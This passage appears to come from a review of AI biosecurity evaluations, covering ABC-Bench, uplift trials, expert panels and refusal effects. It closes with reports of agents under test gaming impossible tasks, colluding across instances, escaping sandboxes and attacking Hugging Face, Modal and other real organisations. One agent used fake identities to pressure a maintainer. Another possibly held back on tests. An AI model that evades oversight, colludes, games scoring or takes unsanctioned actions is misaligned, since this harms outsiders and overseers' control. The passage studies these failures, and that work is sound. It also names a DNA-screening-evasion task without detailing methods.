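
VirBench is useful for risk assessment because it shows how reliably an agent can complete a step that many other projects depend on. It does not measure danger, since its requests are typical of public health work and accurate records would help defenders at least as much as attackers.

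### ABC-Bench

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks closer to a biological threat. SecureBio developed the test (short for Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark), and large AI companies have used it on their own models. Each of its three tasks corresponds to a step towards obtaining a dangerous DNA sequence, though the test does not cover every step. The researchers tested eight models, running each task ten times.

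| Task | What the agent has to do | Mean expert score | Experts | Results for models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragment Design | Design short pieces of DNA that a company could make and a laboratory could join | 0.33 | 12 | Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect score on the samples it did not refuse |
| Screening Evasion | Get a DNA order past the checks that look for dangerous sequences | 0.22 | 13 | The models' weakest task, and three of them refused it completely |
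| Liquid Handling Robot | Write a program that makes a laboratory robot join pieces of DNA | 0.20 | 9 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had perfect scores |

A computer program grades the answers. For the robot task, for example, it uses a simulation to check whether the agent's code runs and whether the robot would move the right amounts of liquid. This makes the results easy to reproduce, and no human or AI grader has to judge whether an answer sounds convincing, but the program can check only the conditions its designers thought of.

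Liu and colleagues report that every model beat the median expert on all three tasks, but this can be true only of the models that attempted them. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every sample of Screening Evasion, even though the researchers worded the task to hide its purpose. Opus 4.6 also refused more than half of the Fragment Design samples, so its perfect score covers less than half of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and the two models that anyone can download rarely refused, so their results are easier to interpret.

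The expert scores look surprisingly low. The participants had a PhD in a relevant field or equivalent experience, at least a year of laboratory work with DNA and at least two years of programming in Python. Yet they scored only a third of the available marks on designing pieces of DNA for assembly, which is a routine task in many laboratories.

The conditions probably explain part of this. The experts could not use AI and had at most five hours for each task. They spent 175 hours in total, an average of almost five hours per attempt across the 34 scored attempts and two incomplete ones that the researchers left out, so many of them were probably short of time. They received $200 for each task they finished, or about $40 an hour if they used all the time, which may not have encouraged much checking.

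Some of their mistakes were in biology and others in program logic. The researchers corrected simple slips, such as wrong indentation, before grading. A laboratory could often avoid the remaining problems by pairing a biologist with a programmer or giving one person another day. The results are good evidence that agents can do this work faster than a single expert, but weaker evidence that they can do things a small team could not.

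The models did best on tasks with published instructions and worst on Screening Evasion, which has no public protocol. Liu and colleagues conclude that models apply established methods well but are weaker at inventing new ones. This conclusion is somewhat uncertain because several of the strongest models refused the task that required the most invention.

### Three experiments with a robot

To test whether success in a simulation carries over to a laboratory, the researchers had OpenAI's o4-mini-high guide a real robot, using a standard commercial kit with harmless DNA. A person photographed the robot's work surface with a webcam, told the model which containers held which materials, and gave it the manufacturer's instructions. The model then calculated the liquid volumes and wrote the robot's program.

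The first versions of the programs often contained mistakes in the robot's programming language. The person passed on the error messages without suggesting a solution, and the model fixed each mistake in one try. Once a program ran without errors, the person did not change it. Sequencing confirmed that all three experiments produced the intended DNA.

With only three attempts, all successful, the 95% interval for the true success rate runs from about 29% to 100%. The kit also made the task easier than much laboratory work, and people handled the steps before and after the robot's part. Even so, the experiments show that a model available in 2025 could turn photographs and a manual into working laboratory automation. Someone with access to such a robot would therefore need less manual skill.

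The model did better with the real robot than in the simulated task. The researchers think this was because the person kept returning error messages until the program worked, while in the simulation the model had software to check its work but did not always do so thoroughly. A harness that made the model run those checks might have closed much of the gap.

### Protein design and specialised software

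ABC-Bench covers DNA but not protein design, which SecureBio tests with ABLE. In ABLE, an agent carries out a protein-design workflow using biological AI tools. The workflow is dual-use because drug developers use similar methods. The tools usually require considerable expertise, so an agent that could run them for a beginner would remove that obstacle.

An agent may also be able to rebuild such a tool. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes ReproBAIT, a test in which agents try to reproduce published biological AI models from the papers that describe them. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards scored between 77.9% and 106.6% across the tasks, in some cases beating the published baseline. If agents can also do this outside the test, withholding a dangerous tool while publishing a detailed paper about it may offer less protection than expected.

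General models may eventually need fewer of these tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that GPT-6 models designed new protein shapes and sequences using only reasoning and ordinary code. An internal model matched or beat specialised models on many of the computer tests, although predicting a protein's complete structure remained a clear weakness. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of attaching to five targets.

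Specialised models still helped to supply sequences and choose which candidates to make for those laboratory tests, so the results are weaker evidence of what GPT-6.2 can do alone. All of this work was for beneficial purposes, and a protein that attaches to its target is still a long way from a drug, let alone a weapon.

OpenAI's biology model GPT-Rosalind-6 is also better than its predecessor at analysing genomic data, succeeding in 37.7% of single attempts compared with 16.7%. According to Infobae, OpenAI ran this test with a different configuration from the one customers use, so customers' results may differ.

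### When a model refuses the task

SecureBio described GPT-5.5's results on ABC-Bench and ABLE as strong but less conclusive than its results on question tests. Tests like these have few tasks, so refusals are a particular problem. Suppose a model refuses three of nine tasks and completes five of the other six. It scores 83% on the tasks it attempted, but its true ability could be from 56% (five of nine) to 89% (eight of nine).

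The tasks a model refuses are likely to be the most dangerous. A model might help with every harmless part of a workflow and refuse the one step that would matter to an attacker. Its score would then be high but a poor measure of risk. If later steps depend on earlier ones, one refusal can also prevent the agent from reaching the rest of the workflow.

Refusals can make a model's test scores understate its capabilities. GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI lets it answer more biology questions and offers it only to approved organisations. On OpenAI's tacit-knowledge questions, Astra refused 29.2% and answered 63.3% correctly, while Rosalind refused 9.4% and answered 78.3% correctly.

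If OpenAI counts refusals as correct, Astra's score rises to 90% but Rosalind's only to 85%. Because the two models share the same weights, this suggests that Astra would have got some of the refused questions wrong. The underlying model would probably score between 78% and 85%, a much narrower range than Astra's own 63% to 90%.

The best solution is to test a version that does not refuse. SecureBio used such a version of GPT-6.2 Astra in its Advanced Screening Evasion test, which measures whether an agent can defeat the software that checks DNA orders. That version scored 69.8%, and the corresponding version of GPT-6 Astra scored 72.8%. Scores this high cast doubt on how much protection the software alone can give. A DNA company can also check who its customers are, but the test does not cover those checks.

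SecureBio used the same test to examine the safeguards. OpenAI has separate filters that block dangerous requests, and the model itself can also refuse. With the filters off, earlier pre-release models refused every request in this test, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of them. Sometimes it replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and went on helping. SecureBio warned that a user might be able to apply that help to something harmful.

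After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request even without the filters. The versions with full safeguards had blocked every request throughout. The model's own refusals still matter, because an attacker may get around the filters and OpenAI may switch them off for trusted users. SecureBio had received access on 26 October, three weeks before the public release, which left just enough time to find the problem, fix it and test again.

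### New tests for GPT-6.2

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) includes several biology tests that go beyond established methods and are relevant to the company's Critical threshold in biology. Turner (2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of these tests in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*.

Bio-Probe tests whether a model can predict the outcome of an experiment. OpenAI collected 21 results from seven academics. The results are unpublished, so the model cannot find them with a search. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. A model that did this well could save time for both legitimate scientists and attackers by helping them avoid experiments that were likely to fail.

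With only 21 results, luck can have a large effect. If half the hypotheses were true, someone guessing would get 15 or more right about 4% of the time, so 15 would be reasonable evidence of skill. But a model that was right 70% of the time would reach 15 in only about 55% of tests. Several results also come from the same academic, and if they concern related experiments, the test provides even less information than its size suggests.

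EUREKA-Bench asks a model to invent a new method for a prediction problem in computational biology, such as how stable a protein is or which bacteria a virus can infect. OpenAI measures how well the method predicts results the model has not seen, and grades its novelty separately. Both scores are necessary because a model could predict well with a standard method or invent one that doesn't work. OpenAI reasons that scientific creativity could lead to dangerous research that is hard to anticipate. Novelty is difficult to grade because a method that looks new may come from a paper the grader has never seen.

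The third test, by Sequitur Research, simulates several weeks of laboratory work. GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and plan how to check the results. It had to design the experiment, operate simulated instruments, handle samples, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, with no guidance after the start. OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be cause for concern.

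Test results differ on how much GPT-6.2 Astra has improved. According to thezvi, Sequitur found large improvements, while OpenAI's tests showed a slight decline for the High threshold and a small gain for the Critical threshold. SecureBio's results were also mixed. Two leading experts in pandemic science, who used a version without safeguards, found the model weak at devising new biological threats. OpenAI had told them to use short, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without specialised knowledge would, so their finding is weaker evidence of what an expert could get from the model.

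thezvi's best guess is that Astra recognised the tests and held back, whether or not it did so deliberately. This is possible, but the model would have had to hold back on some tests and not on Sequitur's, which also concerned biology. A simpler explanation is that Astra has become better at long tasks without learning much more biology. This would fit its faster work on AISI's Zero Energy range.

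Sequitur's simulation assumed an advanced, well-equipped laboratory, which few attackers would have. Simulated experiments also include only the failures their designers programmed, whereas real ones can fail because of an unnoticed problem, such as a contaminated sample or a badly calibrated instrument. Repeating the exercise with real robots and harmless organisms would show how well the model handles such problems, but each attempt could take weeks.

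## Trials with people and expert judgement

Most threat models for biological weapons involve a person who uses an AI model, so evaluators also need to know how much the model helps people. They can give the model to some participants and not to others, or have specialists work with it and judge how helpful it is. Both methods are slow and expensive because a person has to attempt the task or read the answers.

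### How an uplift trial works

In an uplift trial, researchers recruit people who resemble the actor in a threat model and give them all the same task. They randomly assign each person to a group that can use the model or to a control group that has only the tools people would otherwise use, usually the internet. If participants chose their own group, the most motivated might all choose the model and do better because of their motivation, even if the model didn't help.

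A model's test scores do not measure how well people can use it. Beginners may ask the wrong question, misunderstand a correct answer or believe a wrong one, so they may achieve less with the model than its scores suggest. An uplift trial measures what people achieve with the model and compares it with what a control group achieves without it. Estimating marginal risk requires this comparison.

A trial's result depends heavily on who takes part. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, points out that automated tests, questioning by experts and uplift trials each assume a different kind of attacker, and that this assumption is often unstated. Zhang wants evaluators to describe the attacker before they begin, including technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time, much as medical researchers write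 down their plan of analysis before a trial. A trial with students who work alone for a weekend shows little about what a funded team could do in a year, and a written description would make that limitation harder to overlook.

The control group is also hard to design, because ordinary search engines now return answers written by AI. If the control group can see those answers, the trial partly compares one model with another. If the researchers block them, the trial matches the older baselines companies use to judge marginal risk, but it does not show what a new model adds to the models already on sale.

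Researchers also have to define success before they see the results. A strict definition, such as finishing a whole series of experiments, most closely matches the threat, but so few people may succeed that the groups are hard to compare. Measuring partial progress provides more data, but it is a less direct measure of the threat because a half-completed weapons project does not produce a weapon.

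### A laboratory trial with beginners

The main laboratory evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked for up to eight weeks on five tasks. Together, the tasks resemble reverse genetics, in which scientists produce a virus from a copy of its genetic material. The first task tested basic skills, the next three formed the core sequence, and the last involved measuring RNA.

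Participants worked alone, without guidance from anyone in the laboratory. The researchers gave every participant four hours of training in using language models before assigning them to groups. The control group could read online discussion forums but not post questions, because a reply would have been human help. The other group could use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These versions had no safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests), so the trial measured what the models could contribute without that protection.

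Four of the 77 participants with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). One more success in the group with models would have made the counts equal.

The individual tasks gave more data. Hong and colleagues combined them and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore be a modest hindrance, no effect, or more than a doubling of the chance of success. The researchers did this analysis after seeing the results, so it is more useful for suggesting hypotheses for the next trial than for testing them.

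If a 1.4-fold gain applied to each of three independent tasks, people would be 2.7 times as likely to complete all three (1.4³). The completion rates show no sign of such an increase, but nine successes in total are too few to rule it out. Multiplying the gains may also be misleading, because a careful person who completes one task is more likely to complete the next, with or without a model.

The trial's conditions limit what the result shows about attackers. The participants had a laboratory and materials, which a real beginner would have to obtain, but they had only eight weeks and worked alone. A determined group could take much longer and divide up the work. The comparison between the trial's two groups is fair because both faced the same conditions, but a model might help more or less in other circumstances.

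### Could the trial have missed a doubling?

A trial's power is the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size. Suppose the true completion rate is 6.6% with the internet alone, and models double it to 13.2%. The expected difference between the groups is then 6.6 percentage points. With groups of 76 and 77 people, the standard error of that difference is

√(0.066 × 0.934/76 + 0.132 × 0.868/77) ≈ 0.048

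or 4.8 points. By the usual 5% standard, the observed difference is significant only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or about 9.4 points. A doubling falls 2.8 points short of that, which is 0.58 standard errors. The observed difference would be large enough only about 28% of the time, so the power is roughly 0.3.

About seven in ten trials of this size would therefore miss a true doubling. The table gives the same calculation for other effects.

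| True completion rate with models | Multiple of the internet-only rate | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 1.5 | About 10% |
| 13.2% | 2 | About 30% |
| 19.8% | 3 | About 70% |
| 24.9% | 3.8 | About 90% |

These figures are approximate because so few people finished, and the 6.6% is an estimate from only five successes. An exact test would probably have even less power. To detect a doubling 80% of the time, researchers would need about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as each group had.

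Beginners with access to models had a completion rate 0.79 times that of beginners with only the internet, with a rough 95% interval of 0.2 to 2.8. Models could therefore still help beginners in a laboratory, but the trial is good evidence against a very large effect. If the models of mid-2025 had made beginners five times as likely to finish, the trial would almost certainly have detected the difference.

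How reassuring this is depends on how large an increase one worries about. Someone who fears that a chatbot could turn any beginner into a virologist can take the trial as strong evidence that the models of the time could not. A doubling would matter more to someone who thinks many people might try, because twice as many would then succeed.

### Writing a protocol and carrying it out

The UK AI Security Institute found a much larger effect when people had to write instructions instead of following them. It asked people without expertise to write a step-by-step laboratory plan for recovering a virus. Those who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan, compared with a group that had only the internet. The confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 7.9, so chance is very unlikely to explain the whole difference.

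Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 4.7 times the odds does not mean 4.7 times as many people succeeded. If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, their odds would be 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of about 1.2, or a success rate of 54%, which is 2.7 times the internet group's rate. If the internet group's rate were 50%, the same odds ratio would give a rate of about 82%.

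A beginner can fail even with a feasible protocol. Suppose that finishing the laboratory work takes both a feasible protocol and good manual technique. Models raise the share of people with a feasible protocol from 20% to 54%, but only 10% of people in either group have the technique. The share who finish then rises from 2% to 5.4%. In a trial with 77 people per group, about two people would finish in one group and four in the other, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

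The two results can therefore both be right, but they suggest that the advantage in writing does not fully carry over to the laboratory. If models had raised the odds of completing the core sequence 4.7-fold, about 25% of the group with models would have finished, but 5.2% did. The trial had about a 90% chance of detecting an effect that large. Either manual work remained an obstacle or the internet group had found adequate protocols without a model.

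Deciding whether a protocol is feasible also requires judgement. For protocols that models write on their own, AISI uses a ten-point scale on which a score below five means at least one essential component is missing. AI graders assign the scores, and AISI has checked some of the protocols in a laboratory. These checks matter because a plausible plan may contain a fault that appears only when someone tries it.

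Using a model does not always help people with more training either. In *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, Esvelt (2025) asked biologists with graduate training to predict the consequences of a new kind of biological threat. A report describing the threat was about to be published, so participants could not yet look up its findings. Scores did not differ significantly between those who used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and those who used web search.

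Only ten people used the model in that study. If the other group was about the same size, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1.25 standard deviations, which is a very large effect, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller. The study is useful mainly because it tested people on an unfamiliar problem, whereas in most trials people try to reproduce something already in the literature.

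Newer models have since overtaken all the models in these results. Eight weeks in the laboratory, plus recruitment and analysis, is longer than companies usually have between finishing a model and releasing it. SecureBio had three weeks with GPT-6.2 Astra. Companies are therefore unlikely to base the decision to release a particular model on a laboratory trial. However, a trial can still show which quick tests predict success in a laboratory, and companies could then rely on those tests for later models.

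### Expert teams with Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns a well-resourced team that lacks a world-leading specialist, so Anthropic runs the trial with trained scientists rather than beginners. It gives them the model and a difficult research problem, then has other experts grade their work.

In the exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2, teams had 16 hours to work on one of two scenarios. One concerned bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and the other concerned rare earths, a group of metals. Each scenario had 16 participants. thezvi quotes the main results from the system card:

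- No team's report, with this model or any earlier one, has scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- The report with the best overall score came from a team of bacteriophage experts.
- Graders estimated that reproducing the work without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5.
- In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have completed the task in the time without the model, as did 14 of the 16 in the other scenario.

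Sixteen hours is two working days, so the graders' estimate suggests that the model made the teams about 7.5 times as fast. The same calculation gives 4.2 for Opus 5.5, if its teams also had 16 hours. But a plan that scores 3 out of 10 would probably not work, so these figures mostly show how quickly a team can produce a detailed but flawed plan. Producing a plan much faster without making it more feasible brings a team closer to a weapon only if the team can use the time saved to fix the flaws.

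The estimate of 15 days is also a guess, because no team did the task without a model. Graders may have given longer estimates because the reports were longer or covered more ground. The participants had just spent two days relying on the model, which may have made working without it seem harder than it was. A control group with three weeks and no model would show whether the graders were right.

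The card's written comments probably mattered at least as much as the numbers. Mythos 5.2 was good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but it cited papers that were only superficially relevant, overestimated how new its small variations on existing work were, and judged poorly which technical details mattered. The teams also reported practical problems, some of which the card attributes to the software around the model. Better software might therefore raise the scores without a new model.

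### An earlier exercise and its comparison groups

Frontier Design Group ran a similar exercise for Mythos 5.1, using the defensive problem of protecting a crop against an engineered disease. According to Anthropic's system card for that model, five biologists with PhDs each worked with an expert in using language models. Two teams had a specialist in plant disease, and the other three had a general microbiologist. This design tests more directly whether a model can replace specialised knowledge.

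The specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which reports were theirs. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure and had the highest score for innovation. Anthropic and Frontier Design concluded that generalists had largely closed the gap in expertise. Specialists still noticed some technical problems that the model missed, such as a conflict between several changes acting on connected biological pathways.

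Five teams are too few to establish much. Even if the two specialist teams had taken the top two places, this would happen by chance one time in ten, because five teams form ten possible pairs. Every team also had the model, so the exercise cannot show how much of the gap between specialists and generalists the model closed. Measuring that would have required both kinds of team to work without the model too.

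The problem may also have been easier for generalists than weapons work would be. People designing a defence against a crop disease can draw on a large published literature, while CB-2 concerns knowledge that few people have. Using a harmless problem is the responsible choice, but it makes the result less direct evidence about the risk.

### How Anthropic judged CB-2

In its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

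Anthropic gave four reasons why Mythos 5.1 could not replace a scarce specialist: it had few new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, was badly calibrated on technical matters, and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. Later in September, Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of these weaknesses. Mythos 5.2 showed similar faults in its exercise, and the low feasibility scores were consistent with the conclusion that it had not reached CB-2 either.

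thezvi agrees with that conclusion, despite his objection that Anthropic never made clear what score would have changed it. Because the scores rise only a little with each model, he doubts that this method would catch the moment when a model, or a new way of using one, overcame the remaining weaknesses.

Anthropic sets cutoff scores in advance for some automated tests. It regards a score above 0.80 on its long virology tasks as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. These tests concern CB-1, a threshold Anthropic already treats its leading models as having reached, so exceeding the cutoffs had little effect on the decision. Anthropic has published no cutoff for the expert exercises, which carry much more weight for CB-2.

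A threshold score for feasibility would be hard to choose because nobody has reported how a team with a world-leading specialist and no model would score in the same 16 hours. A maximum score of 3 out of 10 is reassuring if such a team would get 9, but it is close to the level Anthropic is worried about if the task is so hard that the team would get only 4. That team's score would be the natural threshold for CB-2, and recruiting even two or three of these rare specialists would help to establish it.

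A single number could be a bad rule. A model might produce a mediocre report overall and still supply the one idea an attacker lacked. Graders might also become stricter or more generous over time, and Anthropic may revise the threshold again. But Anthropic could name a mark without making the decision automatic. If reports from half of the teams scored above 5, for instance, it could commit to treating the model as CB-2 unless it published a reason not to. Outsiders could then see when the company had changed its mind.

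Anthropic's precautions reduce the harm a mistake would cause. The company restricted dual-use biology research with Mythos 5.1 even though it thought the model was below CB-2. However, the people Anthropic approves for fuller access could still use more of the model's abilities, and anyone who stole the model could remove the restrictions.

### Ratings by individual experts

Anthropic also asks specialists to develop catastrophic scenarios with a model. They rate the model's help, or uplift, from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple search) to 4 (rare insights that only a few experts could supply). A separate scale for feasibility runs from 0 to 3.

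Two of the three chemistry experts who tested Mythos 5.1 rated it 3 on the uplift scale, meaning comparable to a knowledgeable specialist. The third rated it 0. The average is 2, which none of them chose. With only three raters, replacing one could move the average from 2 ("saves an expert time") to 3 ("as good as consulting a specialist"). The biology experts gave a median rating of 2. Anthropic reports that no expert has yet given any model a 4.

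Disagreement this large may come more from differences between the experts than from the model. They may have asked different questions, been more or less skilled at using the model, or expected different things from an assistant. The third expert may also have known so much that the model had nothing to add, in which case the 0 would be a poor guide to how much the model would help someone else. If every expert graded the same conversations, the results would show how much of the disagreement comes from the grading.

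The user's expertise can also affect how feasible the plans are. The specialists rated the scenarios they had developed with Mythos 5.1 as largely feasible. A group of Anthropic's science fellows, who were trying to design something new or enhanced, produced plans that graders considered only marginally feasible. The fellows said they needed their own knowledge to ask questions that led to useful answers. The exercises were not identical, but they suggest that the specialists' expertise contributed to the quality of their plans.

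### Three specialists and 22 hours of conversation

SecureBio used a less structured method: 22 hours of conversation between GPT-5.5 and three scientists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience in virology and microbiology. SecureBio wanted to find out how readily the model would answer high-risk questions and how extensive its dual-use knowledge was.

One exchange came close to testing real research ability. A scientist described a set of samples and a research aim, and GPT-5.5 proposed a series of experiments. Its proposal largely matched a study that researchers had since carried out but not published, so the model could not have copied the plan. An ordinary question test could not easily have included this comparison, which needed an expert who knew about the unpublished work. This is a single example, and other experts might have planned the same experiments without a model.

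The scientists also found that the model sometimes helped even when it refused. It usually declined to give practical details and gave general advice instead, but that advice sometimes contained dual-use information. A program that counts refusals would have recorded these answers as safe. The same problem appeared in SecureBio's automated tests, where GPT-5.5 sometimes refused a task and then completed part of it.

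SecureBio inferred from this pattern that the model's caution probably limits its value to beginners more than to experienced people. Beginners need the practical details, while experts may benefit from learning which research problems to concentrate on. This is plausible, but nobody tested it by giving beginners and experts the same answers and comparing what each group could do with them.

Refusals also limited the assessment. The model refused so often in two of the scientists' fields that SecureBio could not establish the full extent of the model's knowledge there, although these were the subjects those scientists were best qualified to judge. A helpful-only version would have been better for measuring knowledge, but the version they had was better for studying refusals.

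### What experts notice and what they miss

Experts can notice when a model is confidently wrong. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 found calculations that were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and precise-looking figures that were guesses. The model also first proposed optimistic plans and dismissed practical obstacles, then readily revised its answers when someone challenged it. A question-and-answer test would not reveal this, because it stops at the model's first answer. According to Anthropic, users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors into their later work.

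That finding also reveals a weakness of testing with experts. They correct the model as they go, perhaps without noticing how much they contribute, so they may overestimate how much it would help a beginner. They may also underestimate it, because advice that is obvious to an expert could be what a beginner lacks. Uplift trials avoid both problems because researchers measure what participants achieve instead of asking experts to estimate it.

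Small panels are also likely to miss rare events. If a model gave an exceptionally dangerous answer in one conversation out of 100, experts who held 30 independent conversations would have about a 26% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.99³⁰). An automated test can cover thousands of conversations, but its designers have to know what to look for. Experts can identify a new kind of failure, and testers can then build an automated test to measure how often it occurs.

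A developer that chooses the experts, pays them and summarises their views has some influence over the result. Outside assessment reduces this problem. Help Net Security reports that AISI, Frontier Design and METR tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. But Frontier Design had also run Anthropic's exercise with Mythos 5.1, so it is less independent of the company's own testing than a government institute would be. Another safeguard is to have graders work without knowing which teams used a model, which is possible only if some teams work without one.

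Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial that measures how much models help experienced biologists, who need less help than beginners to become dangerous and are better at spotting a model's mistakes. Such a trial could use harmless organisms and compare specialists, generalists with a model and generalists without one. It would probably need fewer participants than a trial with beginners, because more would finish, but they would be much harder to recruit.

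## Incidents and observed use outside the tests

In July 2026, two AI companies and a government institute found that agents they were testing had attacked people and organisations outside the tests. Such attacks show that an ability works against systems that weren't built for an experiment, but not how often it would work, because nobody knows how many attempts failed or how many successes went unnoticed. The same is true when people misuse a model, or use one to find flaws in software that others rely on.

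### The breach of Hugging Face

On 8 July, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on the ExploitGym exploitation test, intending them to work offline and separately. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

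OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of one and obtained some private data. Earlier, on 9 July, they had broken into an application on Modal, a cloud platform. An unreleased research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol did most of this, though Sol agents also took part.

The incident began with tasks the agents could not solve. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the incident. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and soon worked out the answers, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.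 The attack did not help them, because OpenAI's scoring program made no such check.

Earlier tests had shown that models had many of the necessary skills. In the spring, for example, GPT-5.5 had completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network. But those tests measured agents working alone, and such scores can make a system look safer than it is. Sol's low score on OpenAI's Sandbox Bench is a poor guide to what a large group of agents could do. If each of 1,200 agents had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of finding a way out of a sandbox, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 70% (1 − 0.999^1200), and that agent could then tell the others.

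The clearest warnings came from the agents' behaviour. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. In early July, agents caused an outage in the service they were using to communicate. The people who repaired it did not know how significant the messages were, and OpenAI resumed its tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists these among several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. METR also found in June that Sol cheated so often that its time horizon was hard to estimate.

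Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, three days before an alarm on OpenAI's network led OpenAI to investigate. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face knew that an autonomous agent was responsible but not which model powered it. A victim that notices an attack may therefore still be unable to tell whose model carried it out.

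The 700 agents shared discoveries and gave each other instructions, so they do not count as 700 separate demonstrations of ability. Some agents read the messages and refused to join in. METR's account has gaps. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 very long transcripts, relying heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable. They did not check OpenAI's own report.

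### The breaches in Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems. All three incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises that Irregular ran for Anthropic. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the machines online.

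In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real internet domain. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In two of those runs, the model wrongly concluded that the company had been deliberately included in the exercise. This was the only incident in which a model continued its attack after working out that the target was probably real.

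Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. An unreleased research model caused the third incident.

These incidents required much less skill than the models had shown in tests. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that Claude used "basic techniques", such as exploiting weak passwords. Mythos Preview had already solved most of AISI's expert-level puzzles in April. The scores were therefore ample evidence that a model could do this if it had internet access, but nobody had noticed that Claude had that access.

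OpenAI's models made a similar mistake in Irregular's exercises. OpenAI (2026) reports that one of them broke into a real website whose domain matched the name of a fictional target. Since models from two companies did this, the test itself is probably at least part of the cause.

The three incidents involved at least six runs, or about 1 in 23,500 of those Anthropic reviewed. This rate is a poor guide to how likely a model is to attack a real company, because few of the runs may have had both an open connection and a fictional target that shared a real company's name. The rate among those runs could be much higher. Anthropic later searched far more widely, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the total rose to four incidents, all in tests by the same partner.

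Some of the attacks dated back to April, and two of the three organisations did not know about them until Anthropic got in touch.

### The UK institute's own incident

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs on two cyber ranges with seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a real attacker would, and had switched off the developers' cyber filters. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

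In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but said the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of its 43 runs and Sol in one of 35. The runs were not independent, because one agent publicly offered to collaborate and left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. Sol also used a credential that an agent from another company had left in public. Most of the 19 unsanctioned actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, so counting them as separate events would exaggerate how often models behave this way.

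AISI's ranges had already shown that models could carry out long attacks, but they did not measure whether an agent would deceive strangers to complete its task. AISI says it had accepted the risk of giving earlier models internet access and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It has since tested for the same behaviour in simulation, where GPT-6 Astra also attempted supply-chain attacks.

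Two explanations make the behaviour less alarming, though neither accounts for all of it. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules, but agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed. The agent may also have thought it was in a fictional scenario, though AISI is unsure to what extent.

The table compares the three sets of incidents. Its OpenAI column concerns the Hugging Face breach.

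| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Blocked, but agents got around the block | On by mistake | On deliberately |
| First known attack on an outsider | 9 July | April | 25 July |
| Tester noticed | 19 July | 23 July | 28 July |
| How the tester noticed | Alarm about activity on its own network | Review of old test runs | Alarm about unusual outgoing traffic |

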